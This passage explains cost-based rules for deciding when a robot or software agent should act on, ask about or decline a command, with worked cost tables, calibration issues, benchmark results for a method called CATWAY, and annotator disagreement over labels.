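The agent needs a table of penalties for each combination of the three labels and three responses. The values below are from Derner, who also includes a column for unsafe commands. They are preferences, not measurements.

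| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decline | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The expected cost of a response is the sum of its three costs, each multiplied by the probability of that label. If a command is clear with probability 0.8, ambiguous with 0.1 and infeasible with 0.1, acting costs 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The next table does this for three invented sets of probabilities:

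| Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cost of declining | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 | Act |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Decline |

Each row contains the same three numbers in a different order, so the entropy over labels is always 0.92 bits. An agent that knew only the entropy would have to respond the same way to all three. A score for how likely the command is to be unclear is more useful, because it separates the first row from the other two. But it is 0.9 in both of those, so the agent needs a probability for every label to decide whether to ask or decline.

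With this cost table, the agent should act if P(clear) is greater than 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible), and decline if P(infeasible) is above 0.75. Otherwise it should ask.

These probabilities have to be calibrated. If the true frequencies behind the first row were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected loss would be 1.3 for acting and 0.8 for asking, so the agent should have asked. An error of the same size matters much less when one response has a far lower expected loss than the others. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the same point about weather-dependent decisions, that good calibration matters most where two actions have equal expected losses.

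The best response can also change when the probabilities don't. If acting on an ambiguous command carried a penalty of 10 because the action couldn't be undone, the expected penalty in the first row would be 1.3 for acting and still 0.9 for asking. An engineer can make this change by editing one number in the table. A conformal set doesn't allow this adjustment, because it lists the plausible labels without their probabilities.

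### How the cost rule performed

CATWAY applies this rule with all four labels. Besides classifying each command ten times, the language model rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household commands, turns the votes and ratings into probabilities. Derner then tested it without further adjustment in the two new robot settings and on TRUST-NAV, a set of navigation commands written by other researchers. The figures are average costs per command over six model configurations:

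| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal set from the ten votes | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Model told the costs and asked to choose | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model asked to choose, without costs | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Telling the model the costs helped, but calculating the decision outside the model helped more on average. Outside the household test, though, the conformal set did about as well as CATWAY. CATWAY also needs 11 model calls per decision, while each simple prompt needs one. CATWAY was cautious, carrying out 72% of the clear household commands, while the plain prompt carried out 92%. All the tests used written scenes rather than physical robots.

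The ratings turned out to be important, because the votes alone gave very coarse probabilities. When all ten answers are "clear", a version of the gate that uses only the votes has to decide how far to trust them. It does so by adding a small number v of imaginary votes for each label:

P(clear) = (10 + v) / (10 + 4v)

With Derner's costs, which include 20 for carrying out an unsafe command, acting on a unanimous vote is worthwhile only if v is below 0.417. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the household data gave v = 0.447 and P(clear) = 0.886. The vote-only gate therefore asked about every command that all ten answers had called clear. The new settings had 42 such commands, and all of them were in fact clear. The next smaller value of v that Derner tried, 0.398, gives P(clear) = 0.897. That increase of about one percentage point would have reduced the average cost in the new settings from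 0.271 to 0.039.

### Labels that people dispute

Measuring calibration means treating the labels as correct, but people often disagree about when an agent should ask. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, had three computer-science students label 156 scenarios in which a software agent is about to act. For each one, the students chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They agreed unanimously on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and all disagreed on the other seven. Their agreement was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 for whether to act at all, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

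Much of that dispute concerns permission, which can be necessary even when the command is clear. Pochampally also designed 12 scenarios to lack a necessary fact, but a majority chose to request it in only eight.

Agreement can look much better when a sample contains many easy cases. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two annotators disagreed about whether a search query was ambiguous in only four of 80 cases. But all four were among the 20 clear queries chosen for being hard, a fifth of that group. Derner's blind check of AmbiK's preference commands matched the intended label for 34 of 40 clear commands and 36 of 40 ambiguous ones.

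Calibration depends on how dataset builders handle disagreement between annotators. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) kept only the instructions on which all three annotators agreed. A threshold calibrated on such data is set without borderline commands, for which its exact position matters most. *ECLAIR* (2025), a dataset of clarifying questions, instead brought in a fourth annotator and, if necessary, a fifth. This keeps the disputed cases but records the majority's view as if it were certain.

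Another possibility is to keep the annotators' individual votes and treat the share for each label as the probability that a given user would see the command that way. Suppose two out of three annotators call a command clear and the third calls it ambiguous. With the losses given above, the expected loss is 1.67 for acting and 0.67 for asking, so the agent should ask. A benchmark that used the majority label would count the question as needless. Three annotators give only a rough estimate, though, and they may not resemble the person the agent works for.

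The way researchers put the question to a model also affects its answer. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. All ten models also stopped to ask less often when they had to carry out the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Calibrating on a model's judgements and then letting it act therefore changes the conditions, even if the commands, model and settings stay the same.

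### Boundaries that move with the agent

Even undisputed labels can go out of date. A gripper that can open jars makes some infeasible commands clear, and a request for a mug is no longer ambiguous once the model has learned which one the person prefers. Pourasghari and colleagues describe a less obvious case, an instruction to pour jam into a red bowl that is upside down in the photograph. Gemma 3 27B's plan was to pour without turning the bowl over, while the plans from Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned it over first. If the label records what the whole agent can do, including its planning, the command was infeasible with the first model and clear with the other two.

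After an upgrade, an engineer has to recheck the labels that depend on what changed. A new gripper may make some infeasible commands feasible, but a command that doesn't specify which mug the user wants is still ambiguous. Replacing the model changes the confidence scores for every example, including those whose labels stay the same, so the engineer has to recompute all the thresholds, using enough examples from each category.
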